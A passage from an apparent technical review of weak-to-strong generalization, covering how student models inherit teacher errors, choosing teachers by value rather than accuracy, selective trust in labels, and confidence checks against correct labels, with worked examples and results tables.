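Suppose $p = 2$, $m = 20$ and $\eta_\ell = 0.4$. The teacher's error is then 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its pictures have the same mix, but 2.8 if 10% of them are unusual. In the second case, the student does worse than its teacher however many pictures it sees.

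The student does not learn to use the teacher's background cue, so it learns the teacher's rule as it applies to the average background in the new pictures. The rule is most accurate for the average background in the teacher's own data, so the student inherits more error the further apart the two averages are.

On four image collections, Liu and colleagues found that when a teacher had learned from a skewed set, the student's gain over the teacher surprisingly shrank as the student's new pictures became more balanced. Balance did help when the teacher had learned from balanced data.

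Their remedy doesn't require anyone to mark which pictures are unusual. After ordinary training, they keep the pictures about which the student is most confident and retrain on those with the loss

$$\frac{1 - \hat p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $\hat p$ is the student's probability for the teacher's label. As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes the usual log-loss, and at $q = 1$ it is the loss $1 - \hat p$, which tolerates evenly spread label errors. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1%, the log-loss is 4.6, but with $q = 0.5$ the penalty is only 1.8, so a wrong label does less damage.

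Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean improvement ranged from 4% to 12% of the previous accuracy, depending on the collection. On pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21%.

These are good results for one kind of systematic error. In the theory, the teacher learns from labels that are right on average, and it goes wrong because it has too few of them. The theory doesn't cover the harder case of a labeller who believes that any bird near water is a water bird.

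### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

If several people or models could supply the labels, picking the most accurate seems sensible. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that it can be the wrong choice. They study students that are linear in their labels, such as a final layer trained on top of a fixed network. In the main case, the student can represent some patterns and filters out all others. Its average squared error is

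$$A + \lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the error it would have even with correct labels and $e_{\parallel}$ is the part of the teacher's error that it can represent.

A teacher with a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 1, is much less accurate than a teacher with a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. But the first teacher's student ends up with an error of $A + 1$, compared with $A + 4$ for the second's. This is because the student copies a teacher's simple, consistent mistakes but may be unaffected by complicated, erratic ones.

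*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. It looks for the explanation in what each model knows that the other doesn't. Together they can answer 85 out of 100 questions if they are both right on the same 45, but only 70 if the teacher can already answer everything the student can. Li and Cai cite this earlier study of 12 model pairs as showing that gains depend on such differences as well as on accuracy.

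Which part of an error the student inherits depends on the truth and can't be worked out from unlabelled data. Li and Cai prove this with three fair coins, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth 1 or −1. One teacher always answers $2u + z + v$ and the other $-2u + z - v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The table gives the average squared errors for two possible truths, one the negative of the other.

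| | Truth is $\frac12 u + v$ | Truth is $-\frac12 u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second teacher | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The teachers' labels are identical in both columns, so however many we collect, we can't tell from them which teacher to use or whether a student will do better or worse than its teacher. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed goals posed the same difficulty because they left behaviour unchanged.

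A few correct labels resolve it, because weighting $k$ teachers well requires estimating at most $k - 1$ unknown numbers, however large the student is. If there are five teachers and 100 correct labels, and the squared size of the labels averages at most 1 for every input, the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most $4/100$.

It is not yet known how often accuracy misleads in practice. In a simulation by Li and Cai, teachers' ranking by accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by value to the student when errors were evenly spread, but only 0.34 when errors were structured. All their experiments were synthetic. Using real images, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) that more accurate teachers produced better students. However, their teachers mostly differed only in the random numbers used to start training,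 so the teachers may all have made similar kinds of mistakes.

### Deciding when to trust a label

A system can choose between the student's label and the teacher's for each question, instead of choosing between teachers. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

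To learn when it is right, the student needs correct answers to some other set of questions. Lang and colleagues used school science questions from the ARC dataset. The table shows the share of the gap that a 14-billion-parameter student recovered when GPT-2 was the teacher.

| Training | Science | Reading | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| Confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
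| Selective use of labels | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |

The extra correct answers explain only part of the improvement. In a test with a stronger teacher, a student that trained on the same answers but didn't use them to select labels recovered less of the gap on all three tasks.

A trust function judges the teacher's answers instead of the student's. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network that uses the teacher's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model as it finishes writing, to predict whether an answer is right. The student then learns only from the answers with the highest scores. The method needs correct answers to other questions of the same format and access to the teacher's hidden state.

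| Task | Student | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

In the first two rows, training on trusted labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones, but so did training on unfiltered labels. In the third row, trusted labels worked better than correct ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter kept. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student still scored 43.6%. In the last row, filtering left most of the gap open.

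Both methods weaken when the kind of question changes. The percentages here show how often a method scores a right answer above a wrong one, and chance is 50%. After training on ARC, the student's predictor reached 89% on other science questions but 48% on school maths. A trust function trained on one large set of multiple-choice questions averaged 92% on five others, but one trained on chess reached only 56% on multiple choice.

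The pictures or questions the teacher labels can also differ from those it learned on. Jeon and colleagues trained teachers on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted ones, covering 19 kinds of corruption. With plain training, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19. The confidence loss helped little. On three other image collections with changed conditions, it recovered 3% of the gap on average, compared with 68% on ordinary photographs.

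Their own method, RAVEN, needs several teachers but no predictor of correctness. The student first learns from examples that all the teachers label the same way. Training then alternates between improving the student and adjusting each teacher's weight, so that the student's answers and the weighted labels match more closely. With three teachers, it recovered 16% of the gap on those collections, and it usually gave the most accurate teacher the highest weight. But if all the teachers make the same mistake on an example, that example is included in the first stage with the wrong label.

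Trust functions have a more basic limitation for learning from people, because they need the supervisor's hidden state and nobody can observe a clerk's. Selective use of labels is easier to apply to human supervisors because it only requires access to the student's internals.

### When the student is confidently wrong

A student can also be confident and systematically wrong. Suppose the teacher correctly puts 80% on "yes", but the student has learned a common misconception and firmly answers "no". The confidence loss sets the target for "yes" at $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 40\%$, which turns a correct label into a wrong one. The same would happen on every question that involves the misconception. Something like this may explain why the confidence loss left the student worse than its teacher on the reading task.

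Selecting confident examples carries a similar risk. When Liu and colleagues combined a teacher trained on skewed data with balanced new pictures, this selection removed a disproportionate number of the unusual pictures. That helped in their tests because it made the student's data more like the teacher's. But unusual pictures, such as cows on sand, are also the ones from which a student could learn that the background doesn't matter.

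The best available reply is to check confidence against a small set of correct labels from the task itself. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this to decide how high a trust score must be. If a fraction $\hat r$ of the $n$ checked labels above some threshold are wrong, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

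If 4% of 500 checked labels are wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 9.5%. In their chess test, they aimed for at most 10% wrong labels and met that target, keeping 16% of the pool.

A model with a low average error rate can still make systematic errors in rare situations. Li and Cai point out that a random sample of correct labels may miss such situations. If 1% of trips are of a type the model always gets wrong, a random check of 100 trips has a 37% chance of including none of them. So someone has to suspect which situations are risky and sample them deliberately.

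The labels must also come from someone who doesn't share the mistake. The travellers could label the clerk's bookings, if they can say which tickets were right.
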